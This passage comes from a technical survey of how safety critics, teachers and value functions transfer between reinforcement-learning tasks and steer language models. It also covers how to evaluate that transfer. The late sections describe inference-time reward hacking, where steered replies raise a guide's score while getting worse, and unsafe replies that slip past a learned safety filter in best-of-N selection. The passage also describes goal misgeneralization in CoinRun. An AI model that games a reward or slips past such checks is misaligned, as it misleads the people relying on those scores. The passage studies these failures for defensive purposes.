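A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, gave the best results. Doubling it made the critic harder to train and too cautious on unfamiliar ground, which lowered returns and sometimes success. Half a second may be enough to catch a stumble, but it would be too short to show that the robot has entered a corridor that ends at a cliff.

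The critics and the controller trained together, so the experiment tests a changed environment but not transfer to a new learner.

### A guide that trains on cost alone

A learner given a critic must still find a safe action itself. Guided safe exploration, the method of Yang and colleagues, instead transfers a policy that can already choose one. If source training only required this guide to avoid danger, it could stand still, so it also receives a reward for the distance it covers. This gives it practice at moving around hazards.

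In the target task, the guide takes over after the student's first unsafe event and also regularises the student, pulling the student's policy towards its own. The student earns a reward for choosing actions as the guide would, multiplied by λ, the penalty that rises while the student exceeds its cost limit. An unsafe student therefore learns mostly to imitate the guide. Once the student meets the limit, λ falls and it can pursue the target task's reward more freely.

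The guide's guarantee assumes that everything relevant to safety works as it did in the source task. Suppose a robot learned to brake two metres before an obstacle and weighs 50% more in the target task. Its sensors give the same readings and its policy chooses the same action, but it may no longer stop in time.

### Training against disturbances

Zubia and colleagues try to prepare the guide for such changes by disturbing its actions during source training. One version adds random noise. Another trains an opponent that pushes the guide's actions towards high cost. A third rewards the guide for varying its choices. The idea is that a heavier robot or a slippery floor has much the same effect as a disturbed action, because the robot doesn't move as its policy specified.

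Their theorem covers a set of possible target dynamics. Let δ be the largest difference between the source dynamics and any member of that set, after translation into the guide's description of states. If the guide stays within its cost limit under all dynamics that differ from the source by up to δ, it also stays within the limit in the target. The proof still requires the three conditions that Yang and colleagues set.

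The hard part is producing a guide that meets this condition. The engineer doesn't know δ, because the target's dynamics are unknown during source training. Stronger disturbances protect against larger changes, but a formula linking the two exists only in special cases. If δ is large, the only safe policy may be something like standing still.

Zubia and colleagues tested guides under 64 combinations of mass and friction, each set between 0.5 and 1.5 times its original value. The table shows the expected cost under the worst combination for a guide trained without disturbances and for the best guide trained with them.

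| Source environment | Cost limit | No disturbance | Best guide with disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed hazard | 5 | 805 | 2.3 |
| Five hazards that change place | 8 | 863 | 91 |
| Eight hazards and eight movable objects | 25 | 537 | 90 |

Disturbances could make a large difference, but a guide met the limit in every combination only in the easiest environment, so the theorem's condition failed in the other two. More noise did not reliably help. In the first environment, one noise level gave a worst-case cost of 874, higher than without noise. Zubia and colleagues warn against comparing noise levels on this evidence, because they trained only one batch of guides.

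A safe guide also did not guarantee a safe student. The test compared the cost of the student's first round of training with that of an agent learning from scratch. For students that choose actions at random from a learned distribution, every guide raised the cost in the worst combination of mass and friction, by between 19% and 264%. Averaged over all combinations, most guides reduced the cost.

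The two results differed widely for one guide in the first environment. When it acted alone, its expected cost never exceeded 3.2. In the worst combination, a student that trained with it had a first-round cost 195% higher than an agent without help, though on average the student's cost was 19% lower. Another kind of student, which chooses one fixed action per state and adds noise for exploration, had a 63% lower cost with the same guide even in the worst combination.

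A likely reason is that the guide's own score comes from episodes it controls from the start. In transfer, it takes over after the student has caused a safety cost, perhaps at high speed and close to a hazard. An engineer should therefore also test the guide from the kinds of situations a beginner would leave it in.

The most encouraging result comes from a full training run in the second environment, with the robot at one and a half times its normal mass and half its normal friction. A student whose guide was trained under random noise was almost completely safe from the first round, and started with a much higher return than a student with an ordinary guide. The result covers only one guide and one combination of mass and friction, so it shows that safe transfer to changed dynamics is possible, but not that it is typical.

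### A teacher for lane changes

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) apply the same approach in *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* to a simulated car that must reach the right-hand lane of a motorway. The teacher trains in a simpler setting, with a bonus for distance and no reward for the task. In the target task, the learner earns reward for speed and for approaching the correct lane, and loses it for collisions.

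The cost rises when the car gets too close to another one. It is zero if the gap is at least the distance the car travels in 1.2 seconds. Otherwise, it is the fraction of that distance that is missing. At 20 metres per second, this distance is 24 metres, so a gap of 18 metres has a cost of 0.25. This gives the teacher a chance to act before a crash, which a cost for collisions alone would not.

If the cost of one step exceeds a threshold τ, the teacher drives for the rest of the episode. The learner always causes the first high-cost step itself, and if that step is a collision, the takeover comes too late. After each round of training, the program adjusts the threshold:

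new τ = τ + 0.5 × (0.05 − recent share of steps driven by the teacher)

If the teacher drove 25% of recent steps, τ falls by 0.1, and the teacher steps in sooner. If it drove 1%, τ rises by 0.02, and the learner gets more freedom. But a low share is weak evidence that the learner is safe, because the share also depends on τ. When τ is high, a learner that often drives fairly close to other cars may trigger few takeovers, and τ then rises further, up to a fixed maximum.

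The teacher also influences what the learner values. The program trains the learner's Q towards

r + β log π_T(a | s) + γV(s′)

where π_T(a | s) is the probability that the teacher would take the learner's action, and β is the multiplier on the cost constraint. Suppose the teacher would keep its speed with probability 0.9 and accelerate with probability 0.01. Before multiplication by β, the penalties are 0.11 and 4.61. If accelerating is worth 1 more than keeping speed under the target reward, the learner prefers it only while β is below about 0.22.

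Like the extra rewards of Centa and Preux, this shaping is not potential-based, so it can change which policy is best while β is above zero. The added terms are never positive, so an episode that ends early collects fewer penalties. If β is large and the teacher disagrees with the learner, this could weaken the learner's incentive to avoid an early crash.

A third component weights the steps that the teacher drove by

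π_S(a | s) / π_T(a | s)

within fixed limits, where π_S is the learner's policy. If the teacher chose an action with probability 0.9 and the learner would choose it with probability 0.09, the step gets a weight of 0.1. This keeps training stable when the two policies differ. It also reduces the weight of the corrections that the learner would be least likely to make itself.

The table shows results in medium traffic after training. Each row that begins with "Without" is for a version with one component removed. The first of these versions uses a fixed takeover setting instead of the adaptive threshold.

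| Driver | Reward | Cost | Crashes | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher alone | 30.37 | 0.25 | 1% | 18.82 |
| Learner before training | 16.29 | 1.96 | 75% | 20.26 |
| Learner after full method | 47.34 | 0.11 | 1% | 21.80 |
| Without adaptive takeover | 46.99 | 0.28 | 6% | 19.27 |
| Without the shaping term | 47.23 | 0.19 | 2% | 21.44 |
| Without sample weighting | 47.04 | 0.14 | 5% | 20.07 |
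| Learner that starts from the teacher's policy and trains on | 44.62 | 0.84 | 3% | 20.48 |
| Constrained learner without a teacher (PPO-Lag) | 42.54 | 0.68 | 5% | 20.31 |

The trained learner drove faster than its teacher at less than half the cost, so it did more than imitate. Its crash rate matched the teacher's to the nearest percentage point. The shaping term lowered the cost from 0.19 to 0.11 but barely changed the reward. The adaptive takeover mattered most, since without it the learner had a slightly higher cost than the teacher and crashed six times as often. A learner that started with a copy of the teacher's policy did not stay as cautious, and after further training its cost was more than three times the teacher's.

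The cost and crash rate were also lower than with the competing methods for most of training. An untrained learner crashed in three out of four episodes, so a teacher that is mediocre at the task can still prevent much of the early harm, provided it is cautious in the target environment too.

Huang and colleagues also tested the trained drivers among cars that followed recorded paths from a Los Angeles motorway. The full method crashed in 9% of episodes, compared with 1% to 2% in simulated traffic. Some of this increase may be due to the test itself, because recorded cars cannot brake or swerve to avoid the learner. The average cost also rose, from 0.11 in medium traffic to 0.73, so the learner kept its distance less well than before. The driver that started from the teacher's policy crashed in 10% of episodes and PPO-Lag in 15%. The full method therefore still ranked first, but its lead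 of one percentage point over simple reuse of the teacher is too small to be a clear difference without many more episodes.

Huang and colleagues do not claim a formal guarantee that the learner meets its cost limit. Their theorem bounds how far the combined driver's return can differ from the teacher's, but it does not bound cost. The bound on return is also loose. If the teacher never intervenes, γ = 0.99 and the learner gives every action a probability of at least 1%, the bound is about 300 times the highest possible return. It becomes informative only when nearly all of the disagreement between the two policies occurs while the teacher is in control.

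The method's main risk is a teacher whose habits are dangerous in the target task. Both safeguards respond to high cost by increasing the teacher's influence, whatever caused the cost. If the teacher brakes too late on a wet road, its driving raises the cost, which increases β and pushes the learner harder to brake late too. An engineer can check for this before training by running the teacher alone in a simulation of the target task. Huang and colleagues report such a test for simulated medium traffic, where the teacher's cost was low, but not for the recorded traffic, where crashes rose most.

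## Value functions that steer another language model

A safety critic or cautious teacher can fail when the target environment responds to actions differently from the source. Language models largely avoid this problem. They write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The state is the prompt plus the reply so far, and the action is the next token. Adding a token to a text always gives the same longer text, so the dynamics are known and identical in every task. (This is true of a single reply. In a conversation, what comes next also depends on the user.)

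The reward usually comes from a reward model, a separate network that scores finished replies, for example for harmlessness. Because there is no reward until the reply ends, the value V of a partial reply is the average score of the finished replies that a particular model would write from that point. An engineer can use V to steer a language model without changing its weights.

### Tilting the next token

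Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, do this in four steps:

1. Let a base model reply to many prompts, and score each finished reply with the reward model.
2. Train a value function to predict the final score from every partial reply.
3. When the base model writes a new reply, take its probability p(z) for each possible next token z, and the value of the text with z added.
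4. Pick the next token with probability proportional to

p(z) × exp(λ V(text + z))

The strength λ sets how much weight the values get. Mudgal and colleagues prove that, at each token, this rule gives the best trade-off between raising the value and staying close to the base model.

Suppose a user asks how to clear a blocked drain. The reward is 1 for a harmless reply and 0 for a harmful one, so V is the chance that the reply will be harmless. The base model has two candidates for the next token. "Bleach" has a probability of 0.8, but usually leads to advice to mix chemicals that give off toxic gas, so its value is 0.2. "Hot", as in hot water, has a probability of 0.2 and a value of 0.9. With λ = 2, the weights are 0.8 × e^0.4 = 1.19 and 0.2 × e^1.8 = 1.21, so the two tokens become almost equally likely.

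| λ | Chance of "bleach" | Chance of "hot" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 11% | 89% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 99.6% |

In another version, the base model writes several short blocks of text, and the system keeps the block with the highest value. In a test of helpfulness and harmlessness, this worked much better than tilting single tokens, which brought little improvement over other methods. Neither version matched best-of-K, in which the model writes K complete replies and the system keeps the one with the highest reward. A larger language model judged helpfulness and harmlessness together, so the test does not show how often replies were harmful.

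### Moving the guide to another model

Mudgal and colleagues trained their value function with PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model, and also used it without retraining to steer two larger models from the same family. They steered one towards longer replies and the other towards more helpful and harmless ones. In both cases this worked about as well as best-of-K. However, when the value function scored pairs of complete replies from a test set, it gave the higher score to the one people preferred only 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model.

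The value model can be much smaller than the language model it steers. In *Q♯*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a value model with 1 billion parameters to improve a language model with 70 billion. Their tasks were mathematical, so the result provides little evidence about safety.

The main remaining difference between models is how each would continue the text. In the drain example, "bleach" has a value of 0.2 because the base model tends to recommend mixing it. A more careful model might go on to warn against mixing, which would make the true value for that model 0.95, but the guide would still use 0.2 and suppress a useful warning. The opposite error is more dangerous, because a guide trained on the careful model would rate "bleach" at 0.95 and not stop a careless model from giving the harmful advice.

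Steering also changes how the text continues, even if the base model stays the same. Zhou and colleagues criticise controlled decoding for using the base model's average returns, which generally don't give the best policy for a complete reply. They also point out that a guide trained only on the base model's own text may be inaccurate on the text that steering produces. In their method, the steered model begins a reply, the base model finishes it, and the reply's score becomes new training data for the guide.

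Models can also differ in where they split text into tokens and in their token vocabularies, as *Rethinking Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains. This matters for methods such as *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (2025), which multiplies a large model's token probabilities by those of a small reward model raised to a power, much as the Actor-Advisor multiplies two policies.

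*Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) matches tokens by the characters they cover. If one model writes "happiness" as a single token and another splits it, the log-probabilities of the pieces add up to a score for the whole word. Values cannot be summed this way, because each one predicts the score of the entire reply. An engineer could instead read the value where both models finish a token, or give the guide whole blocks as plain text.

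### Values from a model aligned to another reward

Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *Transfer Q*, start from an aligned model, meaning one already trained to earn high scores from a reward model. Their method, Transfer Q⋆, takes ten candidates for the next token and has the aligned model finish the reply after each one. The target reward model scores these replies, and the scores replace V in the tilting rule. The aligned model's continuations should be closer to the best possible ones than an unaligned model's, so the scores should better estimate the reward each token can lead to.

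If the model was aligned to a different reward, the method weights each continuation in proportion to

exp((r − r_old) / β)

where r is the target reward, r_old is the old one, and β is the penalty for moving away from the original model during alignment. Suppose that after some token, a model aligned for helpfulness writes a detailed answer 90% of the time and a cautious one 10% of the time. The old reward is 3 for the detailed answer and 1 for the cautious one, and the new reward is 1 and 2. With β = 1, the weights are e⁻² and e¹, or about 0.14 and 2.72. The plain average of the new reward is 1.1, but the weighted average is 1.69, which is what a model aligned to the new reward would get.

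This has a similar aim to re-scoring with successor features, but the old model has to generate new continuations for every token. The published algorithm samples only one continuation per candidate, so in this example it would miss the cautious answer nine times out of ten.

Chakraborty and colleagues prove that the steered model's expected reward falls short of the best possible by at most

β × KL(best policy, original model) − α × h

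KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. The parameter α controls how close the steered model stays to the aligned one, and h measures how far it moves away. The bound is tight if β is small or the original model is already close to the best policy.

The bound can also be very loose. If a single reply is best, the KL term is the negative log probability that the original model writes exactly that reply. For a reply of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.6, this is about 51. With β = 0.1, the first term allows a shortfall of 5.1, so the bound is useless if rewards lie between 0 and 1. The analysis covers only models aligned to the target reward, so the bound has no term for the difference between two rewards.

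In three tests with models aligned to the target reward, GPT-4 rated Transfer Q⋆'s replies at least as highly as those from a simplified version of controlled decoding, without its trained module, for 65% to 67% of prompts. With a different target reward, Transfer Q⋆ achieved the highest average reward, including when the old reward model came from the Pythia family and the new one from Llama. Chakraborty and colleagues did not count harmful replies separately. GPT-4 rated relevance, accuracy and insight, so a well-written harmful answer could have scored highly.

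### Measuring harmful replies

Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, do measure harm. They replace the tilt with a filter that allows a token only if the predicted chance of a safe reply is at least c. With c = 0.5, the filter blocks "bleach", and the model writes "hot" instead. If no sampled token passes, the system picks the sampled token with the highest value, much as Srinivasan and colleagues' filter picks the action with the lowest risk.

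A filter is less sensitive than a tilt to small errors in the guide, provided few values are close to the threshold. In the drain example, an error of 0.1 in either value would not change what the filter allows. Under the tilting rule with λ = 10, errors of that size can shift up to 46% of the probability from some tokens to others.

With exact values, filtered replies are never less safe on average than the base model's. Einbinder and colleagues also limit how often the filter changes a reply that would have been safe anyway. If the base model answers every prompt safely 90% of the time and c = 0.5, the filter changes at most 11% of its safe replies. With a learned guide, they set the threshold using a separate set of safe replies. This limits unnecessary changes, but not how many harmful replies get through.

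The table shows the share of harmless replies on three sets of prompts.

| Prompts | No steering | Controlled decoding | Value filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 84% | 90.5% | 93.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76% | 79.5% | 93.5% |
| BeaverTails | 86% | 88.5% | 92.5% |

Both methods reduced harm, but the comparison between them is less clear because controlled decoding ran at λ = 0.2, the weakest setting tried. With values between 0 and 1, that setting changes the odds between two tokens by at most 22% per step. The filter also stayed ahead in most comparisons when Einbinder and colleagues added random noise to the values. But a value function moved to another model may make the same mistake about one kind of text every time, which is a harder test than random noise.

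Another model would need its own guide, because this one reads the hidden states of the model it steers, the internal numbers from which that model predicts its next token. The same Llama model also labelled the guide's training data and judged the final replies. If it misclassifies some kind of harmful text as safe, the guide learns the error and the evaluation does not detect it.

*Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) tested its value models with an evaluator that was independent of both the value models and their reward model. On 100 harmful requests and 100 ordinary instructions, the value models scored better than Transfer Q⋆ when steering two small language models, one Qwen and one Llama. But each value model was about as large as the language model it steered, so the test does not show that a small value model can make a much larger language model safer.

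None of these experiments separately measures how well a guide prevents harm on prompts unlike those it trained on. The closest evidence comes from reasoning tasks. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) compared an ordinary value model with a generative critic, which produces text to reach its estimate, on datasets increasingly unlike their training data. The generative critic's advantage grew as the data became less familiar, and on a set of competition mathematics problems its mean squared error was less than half the ordinary model's. A guide's accuracy on familiar prompts may therefore not predict its accuracy on unfamiliar ones well. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) also found that pretrained robot critics lost their early advantage on unseen objects.

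### Return distributions and cost limits

A guide can also predict the whole distribution of final scores. In Q♯, Zhou and colleagues give each token a weight of

p(z) × E[exp(Z / η)]

where Z is the score that the base model would go on to earn, and a smaller η means stronger steering. This is the exponential from the entropic risk measure, but with a positive β, so it favours uncertain outcomes instead of avoiding them. Suppose two tokens are equally likely, and one always leads to a score of 0.5 while the other leads to 0 or 1 with equal probability. With η = 0.1, the uncertain token gets about 74 times the weight.

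This makes sense if the guide can steer the model towards the score of 1 later, because the only randomness in a single reply comes from the model's choices. But if the guide then fails, half of the replies score 0. That may be acceptable when 0 means a wrong answer in mathematics, but not when it means instructions for making a poison.

Most cautious methods for language models change the model's own weights. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) trains a model to improve its CVaR instead of its average score. *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (2025) applies a risk measure at every token.

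A result in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) helps explain why such estimates are hard to pass on. If two return distributions are a Wasserstein distance W apart, their CVaRs (the average returns over the worst fraction α of outcomes) can differ by up to W/α. For example, if two models' scores lie between 0 and 1 and their distributions are 0.05 apart, the averages of their worst tenths can differ by as much as 0.5.

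Other methods limit cost. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) subtracts a multiple of the predicted cost from the reward and tunes that multiple on a small calibration set. This improved the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, and best-of-N (the same as best-of-K) worked best of the steering methods tested. For token-by-token steering, the method is a heuristic with no exact guarantee.

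*On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) describes a method that tracks how much of a safety budget remains as the model writes. If the method's critic gives a score above 0.5 for staying within the budget, the system uses the critic's estimate of future cost. Otherwise, it applies a fixed penalty. The critic reads the model's hidden states, so it is tied to that model.

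### Text that only looks good

Steering a model with a guide can raise the guide's score while making replies worse. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) shows this with ARGS, a method that adds the guide's score to each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. When ARGS steered an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model more strongly, the average reward rose, but the share of comparisons that GPT-4 judged a win or a tie fell below 40%. A tight cap on the reward prevented this. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which pushing an imperfect reward too far inevitably lowers real performance.

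Adding a safety filter does not necessarily solve the problem. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, study a system that writes N replies, removes those that a learned filter considers unsafe, and returns the remaining one with the highest reward. Suppose 1% of all replies are unsafe, pass the filter and score higher than any safe reply can. The system returns an unsafe reply whenever at least one of these appears, which has a probability of

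1 − 0.99ᴺ

If each reply independently has a 1% chance of being unsafe and passing the filter, the chance that at least one does is about 10% for 10 replies, 63% for 100 and 99% for 500. A filter that is accurate on average can therefore still let an unsafe reply through. In experiments with language models, Wachi and colleagues found that as the number of replies grew, unsafe replies that had passed the filter became more likely to outrank every safe one.

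Their theorems cover choices between complete, independent replies, not token-by-token steering. They therefore apply to best-of-N, which did best in several of the comparisons above. One remedy is to choose at random among the replies that pass the filter, with only a limited preference for high rewards. If 1% of those replies are unsafe, one such limit keeps the chance of returning an unsafe reply below about 11%, however many replies the system writes. Getting that chance reliably below 1% requires a better filter.

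## Testing what carried over

A learner may fail less often in the target task because an advisor's values made it safer, because the task is easy, or because the advisor prevents every accident while the learner stays as dangerous as before. An engineer can distinguish between these explanations by running other agents in the same task and comparing them with the advised learner.

| Agent to compare | What the comparison shows |
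|---|---|
| A learner that starts from scratch, with the same training budget | Whether the advice helped at all |
| A copy of the advisor's network that carries on training in the target task | Whether the chosen form of advice works better than direct fine-tuning |
| The advisor acting alone, without further training | Whether the learner is any safer than the advisor |
| A learner with scrambled advice | Whether the content of the advice mattered |

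To scramble a table of values, the engineer shuffles them among the states that do not end an episode. In the original lava grid, the advisor's values for these cells lie between 42.57 and 49. If the learner uses the shuffled values as potentials, a fall still scores between −43.57 and −50, while a move between two of these cells scores between −7.43 and 5.43. The shuffled values therefore discourage falls almost as strongly as the real ones do. If learners given the real and shuffled values fall equally rarely, the protection came from the zero potential at the end of an episode, and the advisor's knowledge of the grid added nothing. If the teacher instead takes control from the learner, the scrambled version takes over equally often but at random moments. This test belongs in a simulator, because scrambled advice can cause accidents.

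Tests in the video game CoinRun show how a missing comparison can mislead. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where a coin always lay at the right-hand end, then moved the coin. They also worked out how often an agent that could not see the coin would hit it by accident. In a later test, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava, but without the baseline, its score would look like partial success.

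The meaning of "the same budget" depends on whether the advisor already exists. If it does, the learner from scratch should get as many steps in the target task as the advised learner. If the engineer still has to train the advisor, the learner from scratch should get that many steps plus the number the advisor's training would take.

Failures in source training count too. Suppose the advisor causes 300 failures while it trains, and each advised learner causes 10 failures, compared with 60 for a learner from scratch. The advisor saves 50 failures per target task, so it takes seven tasks to prevent more failures than it caused. If the source failures happened in a simulator, they may do no harm, but the engineer should still report them separately.

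### Which failures to count

The count of accidents should begin with the first step in the target task. It should cover the steps an engineer uses to measure how similar the tasks are, and any period in which the learner acts without advice, such as the burn-in that Campbell and colleagues use. It should also cover trial runs. If an engineer tries ten thresholds in the real target task and reports the safest, the accidents in the other nine runs should be counted too.

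Early failures, final failures and the worst outcomes each need their own figure. One way to measure early harm comes from Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a benchmark of simulated robot tasks with cost limits. They average the excess cost over training and divide it by the limit d:

average of max(cost − d, 0) / d

With a cost limit of 25 per episode, an agent that incurs a cost of 75 per episode for the first tenth of training and 20 afterwards scores 0.2, the same as an agent that incurs 30 throughout. Only the first agent ends up within the limit, so this score cannot replace a final test. A final test alone can also miss violations during training. In a task where a humanoid robot had to keep below a speed limit, three of four constrained algorithms exceeded the cost limit during training, although all four met it at the end.

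The final test should run the learner after training has stopped, once with the advisor available and once without. If the learner is safe only with the advisor, the engineer cannot remove the advisor. To measure the worst outcomes, the engineer can average the return over the tenth of episodes with the lowest return and, separately, the cost over the tenth with the highest cost. The engineer should also count timeouts and crashes separately.

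A test that stops as soon as the agent succeeds can miss failures that come afterwards. *Arrive and Survive* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated robots that reach their goal and then fall, or arrive so fast that they run into a wall. In its experiments, episodes continue after the robot reaches the goal, and the paper reports three measures: how long the robot survives, how long it stays at the goal, and how often it reaches the goal. A robot that stands still could score well on survival but would usually score badly on the other two.

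### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a learner completes 100 test episodes without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰

If an agent completes 100 test episodes without a failure, the upper 95% confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3%, because an agent with a 3% failure rate would have just under a 5% chance of completing all 100 without failing. With one failure in 100 episodes, the limit is about 5%. When there are no failures, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of episodes, so showing that the failure rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 episodes without a failure.

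Ratios between small failure rates are even less certain. In the lane-changing study by Huang and colleagues, removing the adaptive takeover raised the crash rate from 1% to 6%. If each figure came from 100 episodes, the 95% range for the ratio would run from about 0.7 to 280, too wide to show which driver was safer or by how much. With 1,000 episodes per driver and the same rates, the range would narrow to about 3 to 13. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between 1% and 2% at the usual 5% significance level requires about 2,300 episodes per driver.

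These figures describe one trained learner. An engineer usually also wants to know whether training again with the same method would produce a safe learner. Suppose nine learners never crash in 100 episodes each, and a tenth crashes in ten of its 100. Pooling all 1,000 episodes gives a crash rate of 1%, with an upper limit of 1.7%. But one of the ten training runs produced a dangerous learner, and the upper limit on the share of such runs is 39%. If only three runs are done and all produce safe learners, that upper limit is 63%.

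Tomilin and colleagues measured how much training runs vary, using 20 runs for each of eight algorithms on eight tasks. The half-width of the 95% confidence interval, as a share of the average score, fell from about 90% with two runs to 40% with three and 22% with five, and changed little after that. On two tasks, the scores from three runs happened to be so close that their interval was narrower than the one from all 20, so a narrow interval from three runs can be a coincidence.

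Running more ordinary episodes is an inefficient way to find rare dangers. If a hazard comes up once in 100 episodes and the learner fails half the time it does, the overall failure rate is 0.5%, and a test of 100 episodes has a 61% chance of showing no failure. Starting 20 simulated episodes right beside the hazard would almost certainly expose the problem. The engineer can then multiply the failure rate in those episodes by how often the hazard comes up to get its contribution to the overall rate. This works only for hazards the engineer already knows about, so ordinary testing is still needed.

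### An early lead that disappears

Advice can help at first and then hold the learner back. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* tested this with a simulated robot arm that picks up household objects. A general-purpose policy proposes several actions, and a critic chooses the one with the highest value. One critic had already trained on 64 tasks, covering eight objects in eight scenes each, while the other started from scratch. In the standard procedure, the robot attempts each task 20 times per iteration, and the critic then trains on the results.

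The pretrained critic began with a much higher success rate, both on new scenes with familiar objects and on new objects. The critic trained from scratch caught up within one iteration and then did better on both. The results are averages over three training runs and measure task success, not accidents. The study suggests that the pretrained critic may have lost plasticity, a network's ability to keep learning, but does not establish the cause.

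Other results in the study show that a critic can be useful in new tasks without further training there. When the training set grew from 64 to 144 tasks, adding soap dispensers and salt and pepper shakers, the robot's success rate on wine bottles, which it had never trained on, rose from 24% to 44%. Only the critic was trained, and the policy stayed the same. On another set of tasks, which had less in common, training brought no gain on unseen tasks. So a critic can be a useful guide on similar tasks and still be a poor starting point for more training. An engineer could keep the old critic fixed as a guide and train a new one beside it. Even a small head start might prevent accidents, because untrained agents often cause the most harm, but the study did not test this.

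The researchers also found that critics predicting return distributions worked poorly when trained on many tasks at once. They suggest that the distributions differed too much between tasks. This is a reason to be cautious about using one distributional advisor for many different tasks.

In *On The Transferability of Deep-Q Networks*, Sabatelli and Geurts (2021) had earlier found that networks trained to estimate Q from screen images often transferred badly. They took a network trained on one Atari game, replaced its last layer with a random one, and trained the whole network on another game. The last layer outputs the Q-values, so the learner received the advisor's image-processing layers but not its values. The results are therefore stronger evidence about fine-tuning than about shaping or other methods that use the advisor's values directly.

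They compared learning curves with

r = (area with transfer − area from scratch) / area from scratch

A positive r is meant to indicate that transfer helped. With one algorithm, r was positive for only 28 of 90 pairs of games. With another, transfer made little difference in most games. Transfer between similar games did not always help either. Ms. Pacman and Bank Heist both take place in mazes, but r was negative in both directions with the first algorithm. With the second, r was negative in one direction and transfer had almost no effect in the other.

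This measure is misleading if scores can be negative. If the area rises from −10 to −5, performance has improved, but r is −0.5. Several results for the game Pong were below −1, which can happen only if the two areas have opposite signs. Subtracting one area from the other avoids the problem.

The evidence was clearer in Catch, a simpler game in which the agent moves a paddle to catch a falling ball. The four versions differed in paddle size, visual noise or orientation, and none of the 12 transfers between them had a positive r. Sabatelli and Geurts then fine-tuned each network on the same version it had trained on, again with a new last layer. Every network ended up worse than one trained from scratch. But when they kept the old layers fixed and trained only the last one, learning was fast and r was positive in all four versions.

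The old layers had therefore kept useful information, and the damage came from training them together with a randomly initialised last layer. Sabatelli and Geurts explain that the parts of the network have to adapt to each other. Transfer did help in a fifth version, which gave a reward only after five catches in a row. An agent trained from scratch learned nothing in this version because it almost never earned a reward.

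A learner with this problem starts ahead of one trained from scratch but later falls behind, even after the advice has stopped. To find the cause, the engineer can train a fresh network on the advised learner's stored experience, with the same number of updates. If the fresh network predicts returns much better, the old network has probably lost some of its ability to learn. If both do badly, the experience may be poor, for example because the advisor kept the learner away from important states. The engineer can also retrain only the old network's last layer. If this works well, the old features are sound and the fault lies in how the engineer fine-tuned them.

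### Values attached to the wrong feature

A value function can pick up details that a policy does not need. Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, give an example from the video game Ninja. Two levels start with the same arrangement of objects, and the best action in both is to move right. But one level takes 24 steps and the other 50, so with a reward of 10 at the goal and γ = 0.99, their values are about 7.9 and 6.1.

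The first screen does not show how long the level is, but a network can still predict both values by remembering that the short level has a black background and the long one a blue background. In a new level, the background is no longer a clue to the length, so the prediction can be wrong even though moving right is still best.

How much this matters depends on the form of advice. An error that is the same for every action does not change which action the advisor recommends. Shaping is more sensitive to such errors. If the background changes from blue to black halfway through a level, the potential may jump from 6.1 to 7.9 and give the learner an extra reward of about 1.75, which can slow learning.

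Raileanu and Fergus use a separate network for the value function and train the policy network to predict advantages. An advantage is how much better an action is than what the agent would normally do in that state, so it depends less on the length of the level than the value does. They report better scores on unseen levels of Procgen, a set of 16 games that includes Ninja, but higher scores do not show that the agents were safer. Their method suggests transferring advantages instead of values when the target task may take much more or less time than the source task.

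The second kind of error is to attach value to something that always appeared together with the goal. In CoinRun, the coin always lay next to a wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues found that, in place of reaching the coin, the policy had learned to move right, while the critic gave its highest values to touching the wall. The policy ran past the wall, so an engineer who only watched this advisor play would misjudge what its values would reward.

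Values can also be right in the source task and wrong in the target. In another game, the agent needed keys to open chests, and only opening a chest earned a reward. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so every key was valuable. When keys outnumbered chests, the agent still tended to collect every key before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

This failure shows up as a high value in a place where the goal is missing. To diagnose it, the engineer can build four scenes: the coin beside the wall, the coin without the wall, the wall without the coin, and neither. A critic that has learned to value the coin should give high values in the first two scenes, and one that has learned to value the wall should give them in the first and third. Ordinary tests in the source task cannot distinguish these critics because the coin and the wall always appeared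 together there.

The same test works for danger. If all the lava in the source task was orange, the engineer can test the safety critic on grey lava and on harmless orange tiles. Colour can influence an agent more than shape does. In an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line in a maze was given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. A safety critic with the same tendency could fail to recognise grey lava as dangerous.

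More varied source training can prevent the problem. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents could find coins anywhere after training with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level. Agents in a maze needed more variety, and relied on the goal's usual location until it could appear across quite a large area. An engineer therefore cannot assume that a little variety is enough, and has to repeat the test with separate features after retraining.

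### States that look too good

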